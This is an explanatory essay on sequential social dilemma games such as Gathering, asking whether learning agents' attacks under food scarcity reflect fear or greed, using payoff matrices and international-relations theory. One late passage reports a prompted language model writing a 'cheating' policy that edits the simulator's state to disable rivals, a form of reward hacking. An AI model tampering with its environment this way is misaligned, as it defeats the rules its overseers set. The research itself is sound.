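# Scarcity, aggression and territorial conflict in sequential social dilemma environments

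## What are these simulated worlds, and what makes an attack in them defensive or predatory?

A sequential social dilemma is a game of many steps in which each player gains from behaviour that leaves the group worse off. Researchers build such games as small simulated worlds, place AI agents in them and record whether the agents share, steal or fight. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, introduced the term and a game called Gathering.

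In Gathering, two agents move around a flat grid with a patch of apples. An agent that steps onto an apple earns one point, and the apple disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Firing it at a rival is called zapping (some papers say "tagging"), and hitting a rival earns no points. An agent that is hit twice is removed from the game for a number of steps called the removal time. During that time, the other agent has the patch to itself.

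Suppose that in the game Gathering, a blue agent turns away from the apples and zaps a red agent that was walking towards them and also had a beam. The attack is defensive if blue fired because red would otherwise have fired first, and predatory if blue fired because it would get more apples alone than by sharing the patch. A recording of the game would look the same in both cases. Later designers have added fruit that stops growing back when agents pick too much of it, land that agents can claim, and agents that run on language models. In several of these worlds, including Gathering, agents attack more often as food becomes scarcer, and in all of them it is similarly unclear whether an attack is defensive or predatory.

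### How the agents learn

The agents in Gathering start with no knowledge of apples or beams and learn about them through reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives a reward or none, and adjusts so that it more often takes the actions that led to reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. Leibo and colleagues gave each agent a neural network that estimates the long-run reward from each of eight possible actions (four steps, two turns, firing, standing still). During training the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes acts at random so that it tries things it would otherwise never do. The share of random actions falls from 100% at the start of training to 10% at the end.

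A world of this kind is called a Markov game. At each step the world is in some state (where the agents stand, which apples are ripe), and all agents act at once. The state and their actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The agents see only part of the state, which researchers call partial observation. In Gathering, an agent sees fifteen squares ahead and ten to either side, so a rival can approach from behind unseen.

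Future rewards also count for less than immediate ones. With the discount factor that Leibo and colleagues used by default, 0.99 per step, an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. A zap earns no immediate reward. Any benefit comes later, as apples eaten in the rival's absence or as hits that the rival never lands, so an agent that discounts steeply has little reason to zap for either purpose.

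Words like "fear" apply to these agents in a limited sense. Each agent learns as though the other were part of the environment, and does not reason about what the other is learning. An agent "expects" an attack only in the sense that its reward estimates are low in situations where, in its experience, a rival tended to fire. Leibo and colleagues claim only that the model covers whatever part of cooperation arises by habit, not conscious deliberation.

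### Greed and fear in a single choice

Long before anyone trained agents on apples, game theorists studied social dilemmas with matrix games, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or to defect. In Gathering, cooperating would mean leaving the other agent alone and defecting would mean attacking it. There are four payoffs. R (reward) goes to each player when both cooperate, and P (punishment) to each when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). The game is a social dilemma if the payoffs meet four conditions:

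1. R > P. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S. Cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition concerns the motives for attacking. T − R is the greed motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful player instead of staying peaceful with it. P − S is the fear motive, the gain from fighting an attacker instead of staying peaceful towards it. Either motive is enough to make a dilemma, and the three standard examples differ in which motives they contain.

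| Game | R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If a player thinks the other will defect with probability q, its expected gain from defecting rather than cooperating is (1 − q)(T − R) + q(P − S). In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1 whatever q is, so the player always defects, and its expectations can't be inferred from its choice. In the Stag Hunt the gain is 2q − 1, so the player defects only if it thinks the other will probably defect too. In Chicken the gain is 1 − 2q, so the player defects only if it thinks the other will probably give way. Expecting an attack therefore makes a player more aggressive in the Stag Hunt and less aggressive in Chicken.

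Scarcity can strengthen either fear or greed. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, discusses the Stag Hunt, in which hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but one who runs after a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest. He argues that if going without food that day means starving, a hunter will probably chase the rabbit even though he prefers venison and largely trusts his companions. In the table's terms, hunger lowers S. If S falls from 0 to −3, the player defects when it thinks the chance of the other defecting is above one in five, instead of one in two. The greed motive is still negative. But scarcity can also raise the greed motive, since an agent with more apples than it can eat gains nothing by having the patch to itself, while an agent with too few gains a good deal. So if agents attack more when food runs short, fear alone or greed alone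 could explain it.

People also disagree about which matrix fits a given conflict. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis that applies Hobbes to learning agents, treats life without government as a Stag Hunt, in which lack of trust is the obstacle to peace. Trust would not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, because a player who was sure the other would cooperate would still do better by defecting.

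### From single choices to policies

A fight over apples takes time, aggression comes in degrees, and each agent can partly see what the other is starting to do and respond. Leibo and colleagues kept the four payoffs but replaced the two choices with policies. They take one policy that counts as cooperative and one that counts as defecting, play them against each other in whole games from a given starting state, and add up each player's expected discounted reward. R is what each player earns when both follow the cooperative policy, T is what the defecting policy earns against the cooperative one, and S and P are defined the same way.

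They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. The payoffs from these policies must meet the four conditions above in at least some starting states. To sort policies into the two sets, the experimenter picks a measure of behaviour and two cut-off values. Policies below the lower cut-off cooperate, policies above the upper one defect, and those in between belong to neither set. For Gathering, the measure was the number of times an agent fired its beam divided by the time both agents were in play.

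Classifying agents by beam rate is a sensible way to measure conflict, but it leaves out motive. An agent that fires only at rivals that have just fired on it can have the same beam rate as one that hunts down every rival it sees, and both then count as defectors. Leibo and colleagues describe greed in Gathering as the temptation to take out a rival and collect all the apples, and fear as the danger that a defecting rival will do the same to oneself. The payoffs therefore give agents two reasons to attack, but they do not show which of these a particular agent's attacks depend on.

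### A test for defence and predation

Defensive escalation is attacking, whether first or in return, because the other agent is expected to attack or to seize what the attacker holds. Opportunistic predation is attacking because it brings a gain, even when the target poses no threat. Both can produce the same zap, so the difference has to lie in what the agent would have done under other conditions. The relevant tests are whether it would still attack if the other agent could not harm it, and whether it would still attack if doing so gained it nothing compared with living next to a peaceful neighbour.

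In the formula above, making the rival harmless sets q to zero and leaves only the greed motive. Removing the gain sets T − R to zero and leaves only the fear motive.

| Still attacks a harmless rival? | Still attacks with nothing to gain? | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Defensive escalation |
| Yes | No | Opportunistic predation |
| Yes | Yes | Each motive is enough alone, or the attacks have some other cause |
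| No | No | It takes both motives together |

An attack by a learning agent may have neither a defensive nor a predatory cause. An agent that acts at random on a tenth of its steps, choosing among eight actions, fires its beam by chance about once every eighty steps. Removing both the threat and the gain would reveal such attacks, because they would continue.

An experimenter can also run the test in two ways, which can give different results. One is to switch off the rival's beam and train new agents from scratch, which shows whether greed alone is enough to produce attacks in that world. The other is to switch off the rival's beam after an agent has finished training. That agent may keep firing out of habit, since it may see nothing to show that the rival has become harmless, so its firing alone is not evidence that it is a predator.

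Exclusion, the use of attacks to keep others away from part of a shared resource, is harder to classify with this test. An agent that stands by the apples and zaps whoever comes near would probably keep zapping if the newcomers were disarmed, because an unarmed newcomer still eats apples. If "harm" means only being zapped, this looks like predation. If harm includes losing apples, a newcomer that cannot harm the guard is one that cannot eat, so the guard has no reason to zap it and the same behaviour looks like defence. The second question is no easier to answer. The guard gains compared with sharing the patch but only avoids a loss compared with owning it, and the rules of Gathering don't settle who owns an apple before somebody eats it.

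States make this ambiguity worse by guarding the land around what they already guard. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new area that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

### Two kinds of conflict with opposite remedies

Jervis described the underlying problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and summarized it in *War and Misperception* (1988). In what he calls the spiral model, two states that could have settled their differences exaggerate each other's hostility. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and the threats confirm the other's suspicion. The cause is often the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. By contrast, in the model that underlies deterrence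 theory, an aggressor underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight, and their attempts at compromise encourage the mistake.

The best response to an attacker depends on why it attacks. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a foreign policy course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that conciliation is safer with a frightened state, because punishment makes it more belligerent, whereas firmness is safer with an aggressor, because concessions invite further demands. Sometimes both approaches work, or neither does, but the choice is critical when one would work and the other would backfire. Something similar holds on the grid. A newcomer that never fires lets a fearful agent learn that it need not attack, but is an easy victim for a predator. Arming the newcomer may deter the predator but will tend to provoke the fearful agent. According to Jervis's 1978 article, the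 problem also depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether observers can tell the two apart.

According to Jervis, people who argue over these two models mostly disagree about the other side's intentions, and the way the conflict unfolds may not show who is right. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds on itself, but Jervis warns that such a process can occur where the spiral model is the wrong explanation. Threats between the United States and Japan mounted through the 1930s, but Jervis thinks they largely revealed that the two countries' goals were already incompatible, because Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China. Likewise, two agents that zap each other more and more during training may have been competing for the same apples from the start.

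An attacker can have both defensive and predatory motives. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that Jervis's models overlook several types of adversary, especially the state that is both greedy and insecure, and he treats greed as a matter of degree. The payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma give an agent both motives, so we have no reason to expect every zap to have a single explanation.

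Historians have few ways of checking any of this. States have tried asking their adversaries what they want, as the United States asked Stalin after the Second World War. Jervis points out that even listening in on the other side's deliberations would not be conclusive, since the other side could use that access to deceive. Historians also cannot test what would have happened had one side been weaker or less afraid. With simulated agents, an experimenter can change a rule and run the world again. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grow back and how long a zapped agent stays out of the game.

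## Why do learning agents attack more when food is scarce?

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of Gathering agents under many combinations of apple respawn time (the number of steps before an eaten apple grows back) and removal time (how long a zapped agent stays out of the game). Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly, which made food scarcer, and when zapped rivals stayed away for longer.

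A zap earns no points, so the beam can help an agent only in the competition for apples. Leibo and colleagues measured the agents' behaviour after 40 million steps of training, or about 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, which gave the agents a lot of time to discover a use for the beam.

### How firing becomes worthwhile to a learner

The neural network inside each agent is called a deep Q-network, and Q(o, a) stands for its estimate of the long-run reward from action a when the agent sees o. After every step, the agent stores what happened, and training on the stored steps moves the estimates by this rule:

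Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, o′ is what it sees next, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The max selects the best action available from the new position. If that position is better than the old estimate implied, the estimate goes up.

Firing earns a reward r of zero, so the estimated value of firing can rise only if it leads to a position to which the network already assigns a high value. The agent first learns that a patch with no rival nearby yields more apples. It then learns to value the second hit, which removes the rival from the patch, and later the first hit and the turn that lined up the shot. The first hits happen by accident, because all actions are random at the beginning of training. Each agent fires on about one step in eight, and some of those shots land.

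### What the beam-use rate counts

Leibo and colleagues compared agents by their beam-use rate:

beam-use rate = beams fired ÷ steps with both agents in play

Dividing shots by only the steps when a rival is present matters because a longer removal time leaves fewer such steps. Suppose an agent needs ten steps and two shots to remove its rival each time the rival comes back. Its beam-use rate is 2/10, or 0.2, whether the rival then stays away for 25 steps or 100. If shots were divided by all steps, the rate would be about 0.06 with the shorter removal and 0.02 with the longer one, and the agent would look more peaceful only because its rival was away for longer.

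The beam-use rate counts shots rather than hits, so an inaccurate agent can score higher than an accurate one that removes its rival more often. It may also count shots fired while the rival is out of the game, since the definition Leibo and colleagues give does not exclude them. An agent that fires only by accident, on one step in eighty, would fire about 12.5 times in a 1,000-step match. If both agents were in the game for only 200 of those steps, its beam-use rate would be 0.06 instead of 0.0125. If those shots did enter the count, some of the rise in beam use with removal time would come from the arithmetic and not from more aggressive behaviour. The effect of apple respawn time is less exposed to this problem but not immune, since scarcity also leads to more removals.

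The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where further learning changed an agent's beam-use rate, it nearly always raised it.

### How much a removed rival is worth

A small calculation shows why scarcity should matter at all. The numbers are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from the experiments. Suppose each agent can gather at most 0.2 apples a step, because it has to walk between them, and the patch supplies s apples a step. Two peaceful agents each get half the supply or 0.2, whichever is smaller. An agent alone gets the whole supply or 0.2, whichever is smaller. Removing the rival therefore gains

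min(0.2, s) − min(0.2, s/2)

apples for every step that the rival is away. Suppose also that aiming and landing two hits costs the attacker eight steps of its ordinary income.

| Supply per step (s) | Income when sharing | Income alone | Gain per step of removal | Attack pays if removal lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 | over 8 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | over 8 steps |
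| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 | over 24 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | never |

At s = 0.3, for example, the attacker gives up 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 apples to aim and recovers them at 0.05 apples a step, which takes 24 steps.

The bottom row corresponds to Leibo and colleagues' explanation for the peace they observed when apples were very abundant. The apples grew back so quickly that one agent could not collect them all. An agent already collecting apples as fast as it could move had nothing to gain from its rival's share, and even the agents that gave the most weight to future reward did not learn to attack in those conditions.

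In the table, an agent gains the most from removing a rival at s = 0.2, where the supply is just enough to keep one agent fully busy. The gain is smaller when food is more plentiful, and also when food is very scarce, because then there is little to win. With a removal time of 25 steps, the attacker gains 1.7 apples at s = 0.2 after accounting for aiming, but only about 0.4 at s = 0.05. A small difference in reward is harder for a noisy learner to detect, so one might expect beam use to peak at moderate scarcity and fall at the extreme.

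Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues report no such peak. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), their summary of the research on DeepMind's website, describes a plot in which aggressiveness rises as apples get scarcer. A few explanations could reconcile this with the arithmetic. The scarcest setting in the experiments may not have been scarce enough to get past the peak. Or the agents may respond mostly to whether an attack brings any net gain, and the break-even removal time stays at eight steps however scarce the food becomes. The example probably also overstates how much food an agent loses by aiming when food is very short. At s = 0.05 a new apple appears only once every twenty steps, so an agent can line up a shot while it waits and lose almost nothing. This last effect seems to me the most interesting to test, since it would mean that agents short of food are aggressive partly because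 they are idle.

The table also shows that longer removals increase both the attacker's gain and the victim's loss. At s = 0.2, the attacker gains 2.5 apples and the victim loses 2.5 when the removal lasts 25 steps. Both figures rise to 10 when it lasts 100 steps. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost", which describes it from the victim's side, but it also determines how long the attacker's advantage lasts. They found more firing with longer removals, as expected from these figures. Agents would fire more whether they were seeking the larger gain or trying to avoid the larger loss by shooting first.

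The victim's loss per step is whatever it would have earned by sharing, so it grows as food becomes more plentiful. At s = 0.4, an agent zapped out of the game loses 0.2 apples a step, the most in the table, while the agent that removed it gains nothing. If agents in abundant worlds are unafraid, it is because their rivals have nothing to gain by zapping them. Scarcity therefore changes both the apples an agent could win and the behaviour of a rival that has trained under the same scarcity. The sweep over respawn times doesn't separate these two effects. Leibo and colleagues also estimated the payoffs of attack and restraint directly, by matching aggressive agents against peaceful ones.

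The example simplifies by assuming that the rival neither shoots back nor dodges. It also assumes that the supply of apples is fixed, but in Gathering an apple's respawn timer starts only when someone eats it.

### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also kept the environment's rules fixed and varied each agent's discount factor, the amount of stored experience it learned from, and the size of its neural network.

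Agents that discounted the future less attacked more readily, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the delay before a zap brings any benefit. In the example above, at s = 0.2 with a discount factor of 0.99, an attack is worthwhile if it removes the rival for more than about nine steps, nearly the same as with no discounting. With a factor of 0.9, it is never worthwhile, however long the rival stays away, because the apples gained later are discounted too heavily to make up for the eight steps of apples lost first. Patience often helps cooperation in repeated games because patient players care about later retaliation, but in Gathering it makes agents more aggressive because an attack gives up apples now for more later.

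In the second experiment, agents that learned from a store of their last million steps were less aggressive than agents that learned from a store of 100,000. According to Leibo and colleagues, more experience of the rival makes it easier to avoid getting zapped, and evasion benefits more from the extra experience than aiming does. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and there is another possible explanation. A store of a million steps reaches back about a thousand episodes, to a time when the rival behaved differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, point out that when several agents learn at once, stored experience may no longer reflect the current situation, which can impede learning. The agents with the larger store may therefore have been less aggressive because they took longer to become good at zapping.

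Larger networks made agents more aggressive, and according to the DeepMind summary, this was true at every level of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of attacking. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to zap the rival it has to track a moving target, turn to line up with it, and fire. A small network may not manage this even when attacking would increase its reward.

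A second game, Wolfpack, supports this reading. Two wolves hunt a prey, and each earns more if both are close by at the capture. Cooperating is the harder skill in this game because a wolf has to coordinate with its partner, and agents with larger networks hunted alone less often. So greater capacity seems to help an agent learn whichever behaviour is harder, peaceful or not.

The network result also makes peaceful behaviour harder to interpret. An agent that leaves its rival alone may have learned that attacking doesn't increase its reward, or it may never have learned to aim. Leibo and colleagues suggest on the DeepMind website that trained agents approximate the rational agent of economics, but if that were strictly true, a bigger network would not change how often agents attack in the same world.

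### Later versions of Gathering

Later researchers have mostly used Gathering to test methods for producing cooperation, without varying the food supply. Wang and colleagues set apples to grow back after 40 steps and removed zapped agents for 20 steps, in training episodes of at most 100 steps. They repeat the finding about scarcity but don't retest it.

Each agent's training reward was its own apples plus a weight times the other agent's apples. A weight of zero produced the defecting policy, and a weight of 0.5 produced the cooperative one. In the example above, a weight of 0.5 halves the reward gained by removing a rival whenever one agent could eat the whole supply, because every apple the attacker gains is one the victim loses.

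Wang and colleagues then trained a second network to estimate from an opponent's moves how cooperative it was, and had their agent respond with a slightly more cooperative policy than the one it detected. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both began by defecting, although this took longer in Gathering than in a simpler fruit game. The delay may come from the detector, which relied mainly on how often the opponent fired, so two agents that start out firing tend to classify each other as defectors and keep firing. Jervis described a similar spiral between states. Like the beam-use rate, the detector can't distinguish defensive shots from predatory ones.

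Researchers have used the name "Gathering" for more than one game, which makes later results easy to misread. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) uses it for the game in which apples regrow faster when other apples are near. Agents in that game can damage the food supply by eating too much, which they can't do in the original Gathering.

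### Agents whose policies a language model writes

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write a policy for Gathering as a Python program. The program can read the position of every agent and apple and the state of every removal timer, whereas Leibo and colleagues' agents saw only the area around them. Ten agents play on a grid of 38 by 16 squares with about 120 apple spots. Apples grow back after 25 steps, and two hits remove an agent for 25 steps. After each trial, the language model receives its program and the results and writes an improved version. It does this three times.

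Gallego compared two kinds of feedback to the model. One gave only the average reward per agent. The other added measures of how the group was doing, including how equally the agents shared the apples and how many agents were in play. The example program he prints for the fuller feedback assigns each square to the agent that can reach it in the fewest steps, and no agent ever fires. The example for reward alone gives each agent a fixed strip of the map and adds combat rules. An agent fires whenever it can finish off a rival straight ahead, chases a wounded rival within eight squares, and fires on anyone within two squares. If it has taken one hit and sees a threat, it flees.

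The scores give little support to Gallego's argument that the combat rules waste actions. Gemini's programs collected 4.59 apples a step with the fuller feedback and 4.58 without it, and Claude's collected 3.53 and 3.47, with a wide spread between runs. About 120 spots that refill every 25 steps can supply at most 4.8 apples a step, so Gemini's programs were close to the ceiling under either kind of feedback. Gallego also says that results under the two kinds converge in Gathering, and that the fuller feedback has a large benefit only in a different game.

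The more useful finding about motive is that the program contained combat rules at all. The model that wrote it was told that all ten agents would run the same program, and its task was to raise their average reward. A zap that moves apples from one copy to another does not raise the average and uses up a step. The model therefore had no reason to write combat rules out of greed or fear of an outside enemy. Its instructions did describe the game as a social dilemma, explain the beam and supply a ready-made function for an "exploitative" action. The model probably wrote combat rules because games described this way usually involve combat. Once the rules were in the program, though, each copy faced rivals that could attack it, so fleeing when wounded made sense.

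A follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), added a coding agent that rewrites the instructions, feedback and helper functions given to the model that writes the policies. With four agents in Gathering, all four runs ended between 2.47 and 2.52 apples per step, up from as low as 0.03. The resulting programs divided the map into territories and sent agents to spots where apples were about to reappear. They also shared the apples almost equally, although the coding agent was only trying to raise the total.

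Gallego writes that the dilemma becomes a problem of joint scheduling because a single program controls every agent, so the cooperation is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. He lists agents with different programs as future work. He kept the respawn time fixed in both studies, so neither shows whether a language model would write more aggressive programs if food were scarcer.

One of Gallego's side experiments hints at what different programs might do. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, he prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write policies that cheat, and ran one cheating agent among nine ordinary ones. One cheating program directly changed the simulator's state, setting its rivals' removal timers to infinity instead of using the beam. Against simple apple collectors, this raised its reward from 17 to 103.

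## Do the payoffs of the Gathering game show greed, fear or both?

Taken at face value, the payoffs mostly show both greed and fear. Leibo and colleagues estimated R, T, S and P for Gathering under many combinations of apple respawn time and removal time. Some combinations produced no social dilemma. The others usually produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both greed and fear give an agent reason to attack.

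This result is stronger evidence about the game's incentives than about why the trained agents fired, partly because of how Leibo and colleagues made the estimates.

### Building the payoff matrix

A complete payoff table for Gathering would need a row for every possible policy, and there are far too many. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the researcher instead picks a few policies, simulates games between them, records the average scores in a small table, and analyses that table in place of the full game. Researchers used this method on trading competitions and automated auctions before applying it to grid worlds, according to *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017).

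Leibo and colleagues applied it to Gathering in four steps:

1. They sorted policies by the world that had produced them. Policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals counted as cooperators. Policies trained with scarce apples and long removals counted as defectors.
2. They drew one cooperator and one defector at random for each of the two players, which gives four possible match-ups.
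3. They played the match-ups for one episode each and entered the rewards in the matching cells of the table.
4. They drew new policies and repeated this until the averages in the cells stopped changing.

They did this for each combination of respawn time and removal time. Their formal definition sorts policies by measured beam rate, but sorting by training world is a reasonable shortcut because the earlier experiment had shown which worlds produce aggressive agents. However, cooperators and defectors sorted this way differ in everything they learned in training, not only in how readily they fire.

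The method draws policies from the same two pools while the rules change, so a difference in greed (T − R) between two settings has to come from the rules and not from a change in the rival's training. The method could therefore show whether scarcity raises greed faster than fear. But the published plot shows only each game's fear, greed and type of dilemma, so a reader can't tell which points come from the scarce worlds.

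### Why fighting back beats submitting

P is higher than S even though an agent that fights back spends time aiming when it could be eating. Leibo and colleagues explain that two aggressive agents typically take turns zapping each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

All four payoffs can be estimated from the illustrative numbers used above for the value of a removed rival. Each agent can gather at most 0.2 apples a step, an attacker needs eight steps to land two hits, and a zapped agent stays away for 25 steps. Suppose also that an attacker gathers nothing while aiming, that a peaceful victim gathers its ordinary share until the second hit, and that two fighters take strict turns. The table shows the apples gathered over 66 steps, the time two fighters take to remove each other once.

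| Supply per step | R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 6.6 | 10 | 1.6 | 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 13.2 | 10 | 3.2 | 5 | −3.2 | 1.8 |

At a supply of 0.2, for example, an agent that attacks a peaceful rival removes it twice in 66 steps and has the patch to itself for 50 of them, which gives the attacker 10 apples. The rival eats for only the other 16 steps and gets 1.6 apples. If the rival fights back, it is out of the game for 25 steps instead of 50 and collects 5 apples.

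In this example, fear is positive at every level of supply, but greed disappears when apples are plentiful. The bottom row is a Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by attacking first but an agent under attack still does better by shooting back. As the supply falls from 0.4 to 0.2, greed rises by 6.6 apples and fear by only 1.6. If the real game behaves similarly, scarcity makes agents more aggressive mainly by giving them a reason to attack first, since they already had a reason to fight back. This is a conjecture, and Leibo and colleagues don't report how greed and fear change with scarcity.

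"Fear" is a slightly misleading name for P − S here, because a fighter in this example collects all its apples while its rival is away. An agent that fights back protects itself, but it also removes its rival from the game for a while, just as its rival does to it. When food is scarce, the same shot would also leave it with more apples against a pacifist.

### What the peaceful agents had little reason to learn

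The cooperators trained in environments where apples grew back quickly and a zapped agent soon returned, so they had little reason to learn to aim or dodge. S may therefore be low partly because these agents are bad at dodging a practised attacker. If so, the fear motive would look larger than it is for a peaceful agent that dodged well.

Suppose the supply is 0.2 and a peaceful agent dodges well enough that the attacker needs 25 steps instead of eight to hit it twice. If the agent loses no apples by dodging, fear falls from 3.4 to 1.7 and greed falls to zero. If it dodges any better than that, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, even though the rules of the world haven't changed. Unskilled victims increase greed more than fear, because attacking them takes few steps.

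I think the best defence of the result is that the sign of the fear motive is hard to reverse. In the example, P stays above S until the attacker needs about 78 steps for each removal. Leibo and colleagues could also reply that ineptitude is part of what they are modelling. They set out to describe how agents behave under a particular learning rule, and they stress that agents learn whether to cooperate at the same time as they learn how. An agent that can't dodge is better off shooting back. This is fair, but the payoffs then depend on the agents' training history, and the same world could be a different kind of dilemma for agents trained differently.

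There is also some evidence that agents like these cope with an unfamiliar partner much better when collecting apples than when fighting. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed, and then matched agents from different runs. In laser tag, a grid game where each successful tag earns a point and the tagged agent reappears elsewhere, these new pairs had a combined score 34% lower than pairs trained together on the smallest map and 72% lower on the largest. In a version of Gathering without any beam, the drop was 0.3%.

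Each mixed match in Leibo and colleagues' table pairs agents from different training worlds, so the same problem could affect their estimates, though probably in the opposite direction. In laser tag the combined score is the number of tags, so the drop means that agents hit strangers less often. A defector in Gathering might likewise be less effective against an unfamiliar cooperator, which would raise S, lower T, and make both greed and fear look smaller. We don't know which effect is larger, because Lanctot and colleagues didn't run their test on Gathering with beams.

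A method from the same paper would give cleaner estimates. Freezing one agent's policy leaves the other with an ordinary single-agent learning problem, so standard reinforcement learning can find a good response. An experimenter could freeze a trained attacker and train two new agents against it, one with a working beam and one without. The difference between their scores would measure the beam's value against that attacker, with both agents dodging as well as training allows. Leibo and colleagues instead sampled from policies they had already trained.

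### From incentives to agents

Even perfect payoff estimates wouldn't show why a particular agent fires. Suppose two agents train at a supply of 0.2 in the example, one beside a rival that never fires and the other beside a rival that fires constantly. Firing earns more reward in both cases, so both agents should learn to do it. Their payoff matrix is the same, even though only the second agent learned to fire while under attack.

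A matrix can still rule out some explanations. If greed is negative and agents attack anyway, profit from peaceful victims can't be the reason. In the example, at a supply of 0.4, an agent gains from firing only if its rival fires. But a Prisoner's Dilemma rules out neither motive, and Leibo and colleagues mostly found Prisoner's Dilemmas. They present the matrices as a description of the game's mixed incentives, and readers are more likely than they are to infer the agents' motives from those incentives.

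Later refinements of the payoff approach have a similar limit. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures the smallest exchange of reward between agents that would align individual and collective interests, and demonstrates the measure on three worlds from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. The measure helps judge how severe a dilemma is, but it doesn't separate greed from fear. Suppose each agent in the example gives a fixed share of its apples to the other. For peace to be the better choice against any rival, that share has to be about 40% at a supply of 0.2 and about 34% at 0.3. The two shares are similar, but at 0.3 nearly all of the exchange is needed to remove fear, since about 1% would be enough to remove greed.

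*Fairness over Equality* (2026) keeps Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma but gives each agent its own R, T, S and P to cover games between unequal agents. Its greed condition requires T > R for both agents, and its fear condition requires P > S for both. If a strong agent gains by attacking a weak one, while the weak one gains only by fighting back, neither condition holds for both agents. The game therefore isn't a social dilemma under this definition, even though it is a clear case of a predator facing a defender.

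A more basic objection is that the agents have only reward estimates and no beliefs for fear to act on. A Gathering agent's policy takes only its current view of the grid as input, so it can't remember whether a rival fired on it fifty steps ago or become wary of a particular opponent during a match. The matrix also describes a choice that the agents never make. Leibo and colleagues say that it summarizes what would happen if players picked a whole policy in a single decision, whereas their trained agents choose a new action at every step.

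But defence doesn't require beliefs. An animal that bites when cornered is defending itself whether or not it has beliefs about its attacker. Suppose that an agent's network gives firing a higher value when a rival is facing the agent than when the rival is the same distance away but facing elsewhere, because in training, rivals facing the agent often went on to zap it. That shot could reasonably be called defensive. An experimenter could check for this by comparing the network's estimates in the two situations, provided that the agent's view shows which way its rival is facing. The payoff matrix doesn't show this difference because it averages over whole episodes.

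### The Civilization Game

In Gathering, the removal time affects both greed and fear, so they are hard to vary separately. A game in Long's thesis looks better suited to separating them, because it has one setting for the reward for attacking and another for the penalty for being attacked.

Up to four agents start in the corners of a small grid, usually 4×4, and take turns. An agent moves one square at a time and claims the squares it passes through. Moving onto another agent's territory is an invasion. On its turn, an agent scores one point for each square it owns, plus 10 if it has just invaded someone, minus 25 if someone has invaded it since its last turn. (One caption in the thesis swaps the 10 and the 25, but the reward formula and the rest of the text use these values.) Invaded agents stay in the game, and every agent can see the whole board. Long made the penalty larger than the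 bonus because Hobbes thought people find the prospect of invasion or death more painful than they find the profits of invasion pleasant.

Long then built a payoff matrix as Leibo and colleagues had done. He counted a policy as cooperative if it made fewer than 5 invasions per hundred moves and as defecting if it made more than 15. His ordinary Q-learning agents were the defectors. The cooperators were agents with three additions inspired by Hobbes. They learned from each other's experience, voted on whether to submit to a sovereign, and received rewards and punishments from it. In the run he prints, R was 0.459, T was 0.446, S was 0.426 and P was 0.455, which gives a greed motive of −0.013 and a fear motive of 0.029 and makes the game a Stag Hunt. Of 15 runs, two-thirds were Stag Hunts, nearly all showed some fear, and a third showed positive greed.

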